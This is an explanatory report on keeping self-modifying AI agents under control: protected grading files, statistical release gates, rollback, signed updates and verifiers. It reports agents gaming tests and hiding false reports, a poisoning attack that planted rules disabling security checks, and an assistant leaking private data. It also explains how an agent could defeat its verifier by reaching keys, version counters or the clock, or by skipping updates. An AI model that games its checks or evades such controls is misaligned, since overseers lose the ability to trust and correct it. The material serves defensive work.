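Hiding the detector did not protect the score, because the detector relied on a log that the agent's own code produced. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) generalises this point: a score depends on every part of the grading that the agent can reach, and agents have already exploited tests, tools, files and reports. For a score to remain evidence, the agent must be unable to write to any of the following:

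| Protected item | What the agent could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Tests and expected answers | Make unfinished work pass |
| Scoring program and its settings | Give itself any score |
| Program that records tool calls | Hide false reports, as variant 114 did |
| Software that runs the tests | Change what counts as a pass |
| Saved results from earlier tests | Pass off an old result as a new one |
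| Archive and lineage record | Conceal an edit or change its history |
| Settings that locate these files | Point the grader to an altered copy |

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping grading scripts, tests and logs in read-only storage outside the agent's sandbox. It also recommends never giving an edited harness wider access than its parent, because an agent that could grant itself new permissions might unlock the protected files.

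The agent can't be the only source for the tool-call record, because it could leave out a call or invent one. The sandbox can log each command as it runs, and the grader can read that log instead. If the agent falsely claimed to have run six tests, the log would have no matching entry.

For the web shop's agent, this means keeping two copies of run_tests.sh. The agent can edit its working copy and skip the slow test while it develops a change. The final check uses the protected copy, which still includes the test. If the test really is unreliable, a developer can remove it from the protected copy.

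Some files also need protection from being read. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not see the benchmark's private tests, but the model that proposed improvements could, so it might have passed the agents hints that helped with those particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this.

*Infinity Machine* (2026) goes further by giving its self-editing research agent no access to the scorers or private tests. The system scores results in a separate sandbox and holds back any edit with a suspiciously large gain until someone reviews it. Even so, two of the private tests had weaknesses that remained exploitable for a full round before the operators fixed them, so a wrong answer could pass without the agent altering the tests.

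A protected test can also miss harm it wasn't designed to measure. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* cites an experiment in which a few poisoned training tasks led an agent to add permanent rules that disabled security checks, such as verifying a website's identity. Those rules affected later, harmless tasks too. A coding score could stay the same or rise after such an edit, because code with fewer security checks has fewer ways to fail.

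### Hyperagents: changing the procedure that makes changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, hand-written procedure to decide what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the tasks and another that modifies the program, including itself. Its initial instruction is just to modify any part of the code.

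This helped most outside programming. In one set of tasks, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In another, it wrote a reward function, the formula that tells a simulated robot in training how well it is doing. The table gives the median test score from five runs, on a different scale for each task:

| Method | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
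| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The same system, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents, with the first agent making every edit | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The gain on paper decisions looks larger than it was because the starting agent scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted system was also too small to rule out chance. Still, the experiment shows that hyperagents could do about as well as that system without a person rewriting the procedure for each new task. On Polyglot, where the original system was already strong, the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's.

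Some of what the hyperagents built was useful on a new task. Zhang and colleagues took the part that makes changes and used it to improve agents that grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. After 50 rounds, it had produced an agent that scored 0.620, while the original version of that part had produced one that scored zero. The advantage was mainly a faster start. After 200 rounds, new hyperagents reached 0.610 and transferred ones 0.640, a difference that could be due to chance.

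The hyperagents wrote their own tools for tracking scores and remembering what had worked. In one saved note, a hyperagent recorded that an agent had started to accept 94% of papers, and suggested a stricter rule. These notes can guide later edits, but the agent can rewrite them, so they can't replace a protected lineage record.

Because the procedure is editable, one bad change can also affect how the system makes every later change. If an edit caused a hyperagent to treat missing log entries as success, its descendants might repeat the mistake in new code. The operator would then have to remove the original line and review everything the altered procedure had produced.

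In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator, the task data, the model and the method of choosing parents outside the agent's control, partly to stop it gaming the evaluation. In a side experiment, they let it rewrite the method of choosing parents, which an agent could use to favour its own descendants regardless of their scores. Its methods averaged 0.491 across the two tasks, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' own method, though none of these differences was statistically significant.

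The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests that future systems might also revise how they are evaluated. That could help when agents outgrow a fixed set of tasks, but a higher score under the new evaluation would no longer show that the agent had improved. An operator would need to test the old and new agents with an evaluator that neither could change.

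## Testing and undoing changes that an agent writes for itself

An evaluator's scores are more trustworthy when the agent can't access the evaluator, but the operator still has to decide which changes to keep. If the operator kept every change that fixed its target failure, many of them would harm the agent's performance on other tasks. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, had agents write new rules for themselves after failures, then replayed earlier tasks with each rule in place. Of the 383 rules they rejected based on these replays, 211 had fixed their target failure but made the agent worse at something it had done well before.

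A release gate is a test that a proposed change must pass before it becomes permanent. To catch rules like those 211, it has to measure what a change breaks as well as what it fixes.

### Evidence-Governed Evolution

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a gate with five steps, under the name Evidence-Governed Evolution:

1. The operator freezes the change, so that its content stays the same throughout testing.
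2. The operator tests it on fresh cases, which the agent has not used to write or tune the change.
3. The change must improve at least one chosen measure by a set margin. It must also keep every protected ability within a set margin of an approved reference version.
4. The change must meet fixed requirements, such as limits on tool permissions and spending. A high score cannot make up for failing one.
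5. The operator releases the change on a small scale and makes it permanent only if it performs well there.

If the agent learns which test cases it failed, it could write a change that passes those cases but improves nothing else. A revised change therefore needs to be tested on new cases.

For each measure, the gate calculates *L*, a cautious estimate of the true improvement. It accepts the change if:

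- *L* ≥ *δ* for at least one chosen measure,
- *L* ≥ −*ε* for every protected ability, and
- the change meets every fixed requirement.

Here *δ* is the smallest improvement worth having, and *ε* is the largest loss the operator will tolerate. The operator sets both for each measure before seeing any results.

The estimate is cautious in two ways. It allows for luck in the choice of cases, and for an evaluator that is too generous to the new version. To measure that generosity, the operator scores a separate set of calibration cases twice. The first score comes from the everyday evaluator, such as an AI model that grades answers, and the second from a more reliable reference, such as trained human graders. The estimate is then:

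*L* = *d* − √(2 ln(1/*e*) / *n*) − *w* − √(8 ln(1/*c*) / *m*)

The evaluator reported an average improvement of *d* over *n* test cases. On *m* calibration cases, it overstated the improvement by an average of *w*. The two square roots allow for chance variation in these averages. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent observations is likely to be from the true average. The chances that these allowances are too small are at most *e* and *c*.

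### A worked example with 5,000 cases

Suppose the web shop's agent proposes a new procedure for handling bug reports. The team has 5,000 test cases and 5,000 calibration cases, and accepts an error chance of 0.001 for each allowance. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.908, so the allowances are:

√(2 × 6.908 / 5,000) ≈ 0.053 for the test cases

√(8 × 6.908 / 5,000) ≈ 0.105 for the calibration cases

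The second is twice the first because the calibration figures can vary over twice the range. Scores run from 0 to 1, so an improvement lies between −1 and 1, and the difference between two reported improvements lies between −2 and 2.

If the evaluator reports an improvement of 0.25 and overstates it by 0.04 on the calibration cases, the estimate is:

*L* = 0.25 − 0.053 − 0.04 − 0.105 = 0.052

The change just passes if the minimum improvement is 0.05. The best estimate of its true benefit is 0.21, so the allowances subtract three-quarters of that estimate.

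It is harder for a change to pass the test on protected abilities. Even if the new procedure doesn't affect how well the agent handles refunds, and the evaluator is accurate, *L* for refunds will be about −0.158, so the change passes only if the team would tolerate a loss of 16 points out of 100. To bring the combined allowances down to two points, the team would need about 311,000 cases of each kind.

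Lonkar's main theorem covers a whole series of changes. This matters because an agent that keeps proposing changes will eventually get a bad one through by luck. With three measures and two allowances each, the error chance for the first change in the example is at most 6 × 0.001, or 0.6%. If the team used the same figures for 100 changes, the limit would be 60%, which is hardly a guarantee. The theorem keeps the total at a chosen level, *α*, by making the error chances smaller for each new change:

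*e* = *c* = 3*α* / (π² *j*² *R*)

Here *j* is the number of the change in the series and *R* is the number of measures. For a total error chance of 5% and three measures, the permitted error chance is 0.0051 for the first change, 0.0013 for the second and 0.0006 for the third. The example's 0.001 is strict enough for the first two changes but not for the third. By the hundredth change, the allowances for 5,000 cases would be 0.076 and 0.152. The team must also keep counting after a rejection, because restarting at one would give the agent more chances to pass by luck.

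If the team follows this schedule, it has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a change that misses its required improvement or harms a protected ability too much. This limit holds only if the cases are independent and represent the agent's real work. Ten requests from one customer's session, for example, are not ten independent cases.

### When the evaluator is too generous

Lonkar simulated the gate to see what calibration adds. Each of 3,000 runs contained ten proposed changes, and each change had an even chance of being helpful or harmful. Helpful changes raised the true score by 0.25 and harmful ones lowered it by 0.10. The evaluator overstated the effect of every change by 0.25, so a harmful change appeared to raise the score by 0.15.

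An ordinary rule, which accounted for random variation but not for the evaluator's tendency to score changes too high, accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of the 3,000 runs. About three runs would be expected to contain no harmful changes by chance, so the rule failed in almost every run where it could have. The calibrated rule accepted no harmful changes in any run.

The calibrated rule also needed more cases to accept all the helpful changes. With 5,000 cases of each kind, it accepted only 66% of them, while the ordinary rule accepted them all. With 20,000 of each kind, the calibrated rule accepted them all too.

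The calibrated rule also depends on representative calibration cases. In another simulation, the evaluator overstated improvements by 0.25 on the test cases but only 0.05 on the calibration cases, and the rule accepted harmful changes in all 3,000 runs. This could happen in practice if a team calibrated its evaluator on short, simple answers and the change made the agent's answers longer and more persuasive.

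Lonkar did not test the method on a real agent, and it could be expensive because it needs many cases. Lonkar calculates that an operator needs 84,564 cases for each measure to be confident of accepting a first change that beats its required margin by 0.10. The operator must run each case on both the old and the new version, so at 10 cents a run, testing one change on one measure would cost about $17,000.

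### Gates on running agents

Tayebati and colleagues used far less evidence. They ran agents with four models on three benchmarks covering everyday apps, command-line work and customer service. When an agent's scores stalled or fell, it could write a rule for itself. It could not edit the evaluator, the gate or the stored cases.

The gate replayed up to three sessions in which the agent had failed and two that included something it had done well. It kept a rule if the target score rose by at least 0.05 in one failed session and no score fell by that much in any session. With five cases and a 5% chance of error, the margin for luck from Hoeffding's inequality would be 1.09. This is more than the largest possible improvement, so Lonkar's acceptance test could never approve a change based on only five cases.

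The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244. On the command-line benchmark, replaying a session would have meant rebuilding the whole test environment, so the gate instead checked whether the original failure became rarer over the next three sessions. It did not check for side effects, and it rejected no rules on this benchmark.

Agents with the gate scored higher than agents that wrote no rules in all 16 comparisons, though only two differences were clearly larger than chance would explain. The study did not include agents that kept every rule they wrote, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gate. Model costs rose by 72%, and tasks took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

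Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, designed a statistical gate for harness changes but left it out of live tests on 52 programming tasks because it took too long to run.

*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) uses a simpler method that counts the tasks that newly fail and the tasks that newly pass, so damage is visible even when the average score rises. However, it decides whether to accept each change by testing it on the same tasks that prompted it, so a change can pass by fitting those tasks. A separate set of tasks is reserved for one final test, which can reveal this problem but comes too late to stop any individual change.

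### Losses that build up over many changes

Small permitted losses can add up over several updates, and an attacker can spread a harmful change across updates in the same way. Lonkar's gate therefore checks protected abilities against a fixed reference version instead of the latest one.

An operator will eventually want a newer reference. Lonkar requires a separate test of the new reference against the old one, with its own permitted loss. If the gate tolerates a loss of 0.05 and the operator has replaced the reference three times, with a permitted loss of 0.02 each time, the most the agent can have lost since the beginning is:

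0.05 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.11

This limit covers only the abilities that the operator measures, and it has the same 5% error chance as the rest of the method.

Changes can also interfere with one another. In one of the runs by Tayebati and colleagues, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 13 active rules in the first quarter of its tasks and 70 in the last. At first it scored 0.017 higher than the agent without rules, but by the end it scored 0.016 lower, even though every rule had passed the gate individually. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the model may have had too many to follow.

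A second check, which tested all the active rules together, did not prevent the decline. It replayed only stored failures and looked for drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, but the decline was smaller and spread over many tasks. An operator could limit the number of active rules, or regularly test the agent with and without the whole set on a fresh sample of ordinary tasks.

### A simulated credit pipeline

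Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, tested a gate for a lender's screening agent. The agent examines alerts about people who may pose a legal risk and decides whether to flag or clear each one. It may change its harness, which consists of its instructions, its tool calls and the way it combines checks, but not its model. Akhtyamov's reason is that a supervisor can review a harness change as a list of edits, each with a cause and a test result, but cannot review new model weights this way.

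The study was a simulation without a language model. A simple program played the agent, and another picked changes at random from a fixed list that included the correct one. Partway through each run, the rules for flagging people changed. The old harness then flagged too many harmless cases, so the agent had to adapt.

The gate tested each change on about 8,000 past cases. It required a statistically clear reduction in the type of error that had prompted the change. It also required that no more than 0.5% of the previously correct answers become wrong. For comparison, Akhtyamov ran the same system with a weaker rule, which accepted any change that reduced the visible errors in recent work. The results cover 90 runs of each:

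| | With the gate | With the weaker rule |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Changes accepted | 144 | 550 |
| Accepted changes that increased errors on separate past cases | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with over 10% of risky cases missed | 0 | 49 |

The weaker rule failed because staff reviewed every flagged case but only 5% of the cleared ones, so they found nearly all the false alarms and few of the missed risks. The easiest way to reduce the errors they found was therefore to stop flagging people.

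For example, one proposal was to ignore official designations of risky people. It removed 287 false alarms and added only four, but the gate rejected it because it would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct answers wrong.

The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The gate's cases and the separate cases came from alternating halves of the same history, so a change that passed one half would nearly always pass the other.

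The gate also rejected correct changes. When Akhtyamov left the past cases labelled under the old rules, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct one 470 times. People therefore have to write down the new rule and relabel the past cases before the agent can adapt. The web shop's team would have the same problem if it changed its refund policy but kept grading the agent on decisions made under the old one.

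The second mistake came from the 0.5% limit. The simulated agent made random errors in 2% of cases, and in the hardest condition these pushed the correct change over the limit. The gate blocked that change in five of the ten runs, which left the average false alarm rate at 18.1% instead of about 2%. Raising the limit to 1% fixed this in all ten runs without letting any harmful change through.

### Risky instructions for a health assistant

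*Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a technical report from the makers of the personal health assistant Kicker, tests a gate with real language models. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, though only the assistant's written instructions could change here. The tests used synthetic accounts, and the assistant could save email drafts but not send them.

The team wrote two deliberately risky changes. One encouraged the assistant to accept reasonable offers on its user's behalf and to keep its reports short. The other also told it to empty the inbox, share any details people requested and stop asking questions. The gate tested the assistant with emails designed to make it reveal private information or agree to something without permission. One email asked it to forward a clinic summary to an outside company. With the second change, the assistant drafted a message containing the private details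 in two of three runs.

Across three models, the gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts to adopt these changes. Twelve failed the safety checks, and eight did not make the assistant useful enough. The gate made the most difference with Qwen3-14B, a small open model. Under its original instructions, that model broke the safety rules in 21 of 140 attacks. One change would have raised this to 39, and the other to 55.

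The 20 rejections are not a detection rate. The attempts repeated the same two changes, both risky by design, so a gate that rejected everything would have scored 21 out of 21. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the changes caused at most one violation, and seven of the eight rejections were about usefulness.

The gate could also try to repair a change by adding standard safety clauses, but all 20 of these repairs failed. In a separate experiment, a language model rewrote the instructions, which worked better for GPT-5.6 Luna. Violations fell from 9 in 84 attacks to none, and the assistant completed all 87 tasks safely, up from 78. But a general rule about the owner's authority that the team had written by hand did just as well, so a few sentences from a developer may be enough for a known problem like this one.

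Zero violations in 84 attacks is compatible with a true violation rate as high as about 3.6% (3 divided by 84). The uncertainty is probably greater, because the 84 attacks were 28 cases, each run three times.

The four gates compare as follows:

| Gate | What the agent can change | Evidence for one decision | Language model in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonkar | Any part of the agent | At least 10,000 cases for each measure | No |
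| Tayebati and colleagues | Written rules | Up to five replayed sessions | Yes |
| Akhtyamov | The harness | About 8,000 past cases | No |
| *Safe Personal RSI* | Written instructions | 16 development cases | Yes |

The two studies that used thousands of cases ran no language model, so each case cost almost nothing. The two that used real models tested only a handful of cases, which can reveal common failures but not rare ones. To get stronger evidence at an affordable cost, a team could test small changes on a few cases and run large tests only on changes that affect many tasks.

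### Approving a range of changes in advance

Each change needs authorisation as well as testing, and an agent may make several changes a day. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a precedent for approving a range of changes at once.

Manufacturers of medical devices that use AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, manufacturers can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

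According to Healthcare Dive, a plan describes the planned changes, sets out how the manufacturer will check that the device remains safe and effective, and assesses the benefits and risks. The changes must be specific enough to test and must stay within the device's intended use. Writing about an earlier version of the guidance, RAPS (2024), a professional body for regulatory staff, reported that the FDA reviews every change in the plan. If the agency and the manufacturer cannot resolve a problem with the plan, the FDA may authorise the device without it.

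The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. Akhtyamov points out that for high-risk systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

A plan for the web shop's agent might look like this:

| Change to run_tests.sh | Approval |
|---|---|
| Run the tests in a different order | Approved in advance if every test still runs |
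| Allow a slow test up to two minutes | Approved in advance if the test still passes on working code and fails on broken code |
| Skip a test | A developer must approve it |
| Change the plan or the release gate | The agent may not propose it |

The last row has a parallel in *RegenHarness* (2026), a design for robots in which the program that proposes updates is not allowed to weaken the rule for accepting them.

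The comparison with medical devices has limits. A manufacturer writes and tests its own changes and answers to the FDA for the results, whereas an agent cannot take responsibility for its changes. A plan also works best for changes that people can list beforehand, such as adjusting a time limit between one and two minutes. A safe range is much harder to define for new instructions in ordinary language, because one added sentence can affect every task.

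There is also little experience with these plans to draw on. Most makers of AI-enabled devices do not use them, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

### Releasing a change on a small scale

A change that passes its tests may still fail in real use. Lonkar's last step is therefore a trial in which only a few users get the change, or the changed agent has limited access to tools and data. The operator decides beforehand what would end the trial and who can stop it. The agent must not edit itself during the trial, because the operator would then be observing an untested version.

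A small release is better at limiting harm than at finding rare problems. If a change causes a serious mistake once in 1,000 tasks, a trial of 200 tasks has only an 18% chance of revealing it:

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18

The trial still reduces the number of tasks to review when a problem turns up later. Suppose the web shop's agent handles 50 tasks a day and the team discovers a fault in the new version after six days. The team has 300 tasks to review if the new version handled all of them, but only 30 if it handled 10%.

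### Returning to an earlier version

When a change turns out badly, the operator will want to restore the old version. TUF allows this because the publisher can list the old release in a new edition of the targets file.

An attacker cannot return clients to an earlier release by replaying an old edition. Suppose edition 19 lists release 4 of the team's harness, edition 20 lists release 5, which contains the bad change, and edition 21 lists release 4 again. Clients that have received edition 20 accept edition 21 but refuse edition 19, although both list release 4.

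Restoring an earlier version is easier if the operator plans for it before each change. *RegenHarness* requires every proposed change to specify the version that the system will return to if the release fails.

For an ordinary program, the old files may be enough. An agent's behaviour also depends on what it has stored and what it can access:

| Item | What can go wrong if the operator restores only the code |
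|---|---|
| Memory | Notes written under the bad version continue to influence the agent |
| Permissions | The old version keeps access that the operator granted only to the new one |
| Test results | A pass that the new version earned makes the old one look tested |
| Tool versions | The old instructions call a tool in a way it no longer supports |
| Model | The old instructions have a different effect on a newer model |

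To undo a change, the operator should restore the old settings from a backup and then reapply any permission revocations made since that backup. If a developer withdrew the agent's access to customer records on Wednesday, restoring Monday's permissions alone would return that access. The operator should also leave test results in the record, each with the hash of the version tested.

Deleting an entry from an agent's memory may not remove it permanently. In *Safe Personal RSI*, the team deleted a travel plan from the assistant's memory and confirmed that it was gone from the database. The entry was back after the assistant had been idle for 11 minutes, probably because the assistant had extracted it again from the original message and conversation, which were still available. An agent could recover a bad rule in the same way, from the logs of the tasks that led it to write the rule. The operator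 would also have to remove those sources or block the agent from learning from them.

Sometimes an operator can't fix an agent by undoing a single change. In the run where 70 rules gradually made an agent worse, each rule had passed its own test, so the operator would have to restore an earlier set of rules. Removing one rule could also invalidate the tests of later ones, because the agent passed those tests with the earlier rule in place.

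Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Safe to Resume?* that an agent can be unsafe to resume even after its state is restored perfectly, because that state may no longer fit the files, permissions and outside events around the agent.

### Messages and payments

Restoring an agent does not undo what it has already done in the outside world. If the web shop's agent refunded a customer on Wednesday, returning the agent to Tuesday's state does not bring the money back. It may even cause a second refund, because the restored agent has no memory of the first. To prevent this, the payment system should keep its own record of each refund and refuse duplicates.

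Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions before a change takes effect and applying stricter controls to them. During a small release, the agent could save its emails as drafts and prepare refunds for a person to approve. Reviewing these takes staff time, but mistakes can be corrected before an email is sent or a refund is issued.

The operator needs a way to compensate for actions the agent has already taken. A second payment can correct one that was too small, and a follow-up email can correct a wrong delivery date. Disclosures are harder to remedy. If an assistant has emailed a user's medical details to a stranger, the operator can tell the user what happened and ask the recipient to delete the message, but cannot make the information private again.

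## Whether the threat models fit a self-modifying agent

The release gates and payment limits that govern an agent are programs too, and the agent may be able to edit them. TUF and Uptane have no rule for this. Even Uptane, which allows for an attacker inside the vehicle, assumes that the vehicle gets its software from someone else.

### Five assumptions and three kinds of change

The update frameworks rely on five assumptions. Their designers state some of them, and the rest follow from how the systems work.

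| Assumption | Third-party tool | Model update | Self-written patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verifier works correctly | Usually, but four coding agents failed to check their pins | Yes for downloaded weights, but customers cannot check a model that a provider runs | Only if the agent cannot edit the verifier |
| The publisher's internal processes are secure | Not always, as with Amazon Q and Cline | Uncertain, since 250 poisoned documents can plant a simple backdoor | No, if the agent reads text from strangers while it writes the patch |
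| Different parties write and install the change | Yes | Yes | No, unless the operator separates them |
| The change arrives as an identifiable file | Not for remote tools or linked web pages | Only for downloaded weights | Only if something makes the agent submit it |
| The client wants the newest version | Usually, perhaps after a short wait | Often not, because a new model invalidates old tests | No, because the newest version is the least tested |

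An older edition of Uptane's standard calls for implementers to patch bugs promptly, so it treats a faulty verifier as an accident that somebody will repair. A self-modifying agent might change the verifier during ordinary work, for example to get rid of an error message.

The third assumption causes the most trouble. If a harness automatically signs whatever the agent saves, then in Samuel and colleagues' threat model the agent effectively has the signing key, and so does anyone who can steer the agent with a malicious web page or bug report.

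The last assumption is easier to fix. The Darwin Gödel Machine discarded about half of its new variants, so an operator would want the newest approved version rather than simply the newest. TUF can provide that if the approvers hold the targets keys.

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a threat model that fits a self-modifying agent better. The attacker controls the whole agent, including its code, memory, settings and choice of model. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the list of approved versions, the record of permissions and the program that enforces them outside the parts of the system that the agent can change.

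### The dispute over signatures

*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) argues that signatures remain necessary when an AI system chooses software. A registry can check who uploads a package, but only a signature stays with the package when it is copied to a company's cache or an offline network. An agent that selects packages is another party people have to trust, and it may fetch a compromised package or an imitation of a well-known one. If the agent had to verify a signature first, people could later check what it had selected and who had published it, and attackers would find it harder to impersonate known publishers.

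Badhe and Tiwari call SBOMs, SLSA and Sigstore "fundamentally blind" to how a language model interprets a package. A valid signature doesn't show whether a skill's description will lead an agent to prefer it, or what the agent will do after reading its instructions.

The two positions are largely compatible. Badhe and Tiwari list six attacks on stored skills. Three depend on meaning: excessive permissions, misleading descriptions and hidden instructions. Signature checks catch two others, a missing signature and a file altered after signing. The sixth is an old, vulnerable version with a valid signature, which TUF's version numbers and expiry dates deal with. Kalu and Davis describe signing as a "baseline layer of defense", which allows for also testing how a model behaves.

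A team that has tested how its model responds to a SKILL.md can sign the result together with the file's hash and the model's name. Anyone who later relies on the test can then confirm that it applies to the same text and the same named model.

Kalu and Davis are less convincing about imitation packages. They cite solana-py, a Python package from 2022 that posed as the real solana library and stole cryptocurrency keys. As with ClawHub's imitation names, a signature would have helped only if the agent had known who publishes the real library.

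When an agent patches itself, its signature on the patch adds little, because the team already knows the agent wrote it. Signatures from testers and approvers are more useful, provided they examined the patch before signing.

### One patch, from proposal to installation

Suppose one of the web shop's checkout tests fails now and then. The agent proposes that run_tests.sh should run a failing test up to three times in total and report a pass if any attempt succeeds. This may be a sensible way to handle an unreliable test. But if a real bug makes checkout fail 30% of the time, the old script reports it in 30% of runs and the new one in only 2.7% (0.3³).

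A design that separates the author, tester, approvers and installer could handle the patch like this:

1. **Proposal.** The agent edits its working copy and submits the change, along with the hash of the approved version it started from. It cannot write to the approved copy.
2. **Build and test.** A separate service freezes the patch, applies it to the approved version and runs the result in a sandbox without internet access. It tries the new script on working shop code and on deliberately broken copies, including one with an occasional fault. It signs a report that contains the new script's hash and the test results.
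3. **Approval.** A developer and an independent review service each examine the patch and the report. If both accept it, each uses its own key to sign the new hash, a version number and an expiry date.
4. **Installation.** A verifier running under a different user account checks the signatures, hash, version number and expiry date. It then replaces the approved copy, which the agent can read but not change.

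Here, the report would show that the new script usually misses the intermittent fault, so the developer should reject the patch. The agent could then propose a version that retries the test but still reports every failed attempt.

The Update Framework (TUF) could implement much of this. The two approvers would each hold a targets key, with a signature threshold of two so that both must sign. TUF's specification lets publishers attach extra information to each file's entry, so the signed metadata could include the hash of the test report. TUF doesn't install files, so the operator must also protect the program that does.

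The design follows four controls from Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*:

| Control | In the example |
|---|---|
| Limit what the system may modify | The agent can edit only its working copy |
| Test changes before they take effect | The separate service runs the patch in a sandbox |
| Keep verification and approval independent of the proposer | The developer and review service hold their own keys |
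| Record changes so that people can trace and repair them | The verifier keeps each patch with its report and signatures |

Gong and colleagues ask for stronger separation when a change affects an evaluator, as this one does. The update must not be able to modify or replace the approver's authority. The test service therefore shouldn't use run_tests.sh to decide whether the new run_tests.sh works.

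They also warn that two verifiers are not independent if they share blind spots. A review service built on the agent's own model might miss the same problem with retries. Zhu and Wang judge independence by who ultimately controls each approver, not by its name, so an agent that set up five reviewers could not use them to approve its own change.

### If the agent can reach the keys, records or clock

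In the earlier example, with a threshold of two keys out of three and a 5% chance of theft for each, the risk of a forged approval was 0.725%. If the agent can already use one key, it needs only one of the other two, so the risk rises to:

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

That is more than 13 times as high. If a developer's key is on the laptop where the agent runs commands, the agent may also be able to run the signing program itself, without stealing anything.

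The verifier's stored version number also needs protection. Suppose the verifier has recorded edition 12 of the metadata, and edition 9 approved a weaker test runner. If the agent changes the stored number to 8, the verifier will accept edition 9 again, as long as that edition hasn't expired. Raising the number to 900,000 has the same effect as a fast-forward attack, and the agent could raise it again after each repair. An agent that could replace the stored root file could list its own keys there.

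An agent that controls the clock could also get around expiry dates. If it set the clock back a month, an approval that expired last week would look valid. If it also controlled the version number, it could reinstall any test runner the team had ever approved. Setting the clock forward would block updates, and the failure would look like an ordinary outage. The verifier therefore needs a time source that the agent cannot alter.

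An agent may also decline an update. Under The Update Framework, the application decides whether to download an available file. If the agent runs the updater, it could skip a release that removes one of its own rules. Even an agent with no wish to avoid control might postpone an update that would interrupt an urgent task.

A scheduler outside the agent can install updates without the agent's approval. Other systems can reject outdated agents. In Zhu and Wang's design, a separate program checks that the agent is running a current version whenever it attempts a protected action, such as a payment. An agent that has been offline for a week and is running a withdrawn version is therefore blocked the first time it attempts such an action. This works only if every protected action passes through that program.

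The location of these files matters because coding agents often treat edits inside a project as routine. *AuthorityLens* (2026), an analysis of who can authorise agents' actions, describes a coding agent whose Ask and Auto settings both accept such edits without review. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an AI classifier replaces most permission prompts in that mode, but edits inside the project skip it because developers can review them later. An agent could therefore change run_tests.sh in the project folder without triggering either check. The approved copy, the keys and the verifier's records should be stored where the agent's account cannot write.

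### When an approval expires

TUF rejects expired metadata but leaves the handling of already installed software to the application. An agent's operator could stop the agent or reduce its permissions.

Stopping the agent limits the harm most reliably, but it can cause other problems. If the agent stops after sending a refund and before recording it, somebody may send the refund again. If a company stopped all 200 of its agents whenever approvals expired, attackers could easily shut them down by blocking the renewals. The agents could also stop over a long holiday if nobody renewed the approvals.

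An expired approval shows only that nobody has recently confirmed the version. A mismatched hash is stronger evidence of a problem, so it justifies a stronger response:

| What the verifier finds | Suggested response |
|---|---|
| The approval has expired, but the files match | Complete or cancel the current action, then allow only reading and drafting |
| The approvers have withdrawn this version | Stop the agent and restore an approved version |
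| The files do not match the approved hash | Stop the agent and keep its logs |
| The clock or stored version number has moved far backwards | Stop the agent and inspect the verifier |

When an agent's approval expires, the permissions it keeps need to be chosen carefully. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that reading a sensitive file and sending an email may each be acceptable, but doing one after the other could leak the file. The agent might therefore keep its access to customer records but lose the ability to send anything out. It should also lose permission to modify itself, because any new change would build on a version that nobody has recently approved.

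The operator should enforce these limits outside the agent, for example by letting the agent's payment credentials expire. Anthropic's Claude Code has a related rule in auto mode. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person. If no user is present, it ends the process.

### ClosureBound: approving dependencies and effects

An approval of run_tests.sh may not cover the test library that the script calls, which could change the next day. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes ClosureBound, which ties an approval to everything a skill depends on and to what the skill may do.

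In their example, a user allows a skill to make one payment to a particular supplier. The skill uses version 2.1 of a bank-transfer helper, but later switches to version 2.2, which changes the recipient. The payment skill's own files and signature have not changed, so checking them would not stop the payment.

ClosureBound maps the skill's instructions, files, packages, tools, models and outside services, together with the connections between them. It then computes one hash for the whole map. Just before the payment takes effect, a monitor builds the map again and converts the request into a standard description that includes the recipient, currency and amount. It allows the payment only if:

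- the current map has the same hash as the approved one,
- the payment is within the approved limits, and
- the approval is still valid for this user and task.

The agent can't avoid the limits by paying through a command line instead of the payment tool, provided that the monitor covers both routes.

This would close much of the tool update gap, because new code would cancel the old permission. It would also catch a replaced web page if the map included the page's content. For a tool on a remote server, the monitor still depends on what the maintainer can prove.

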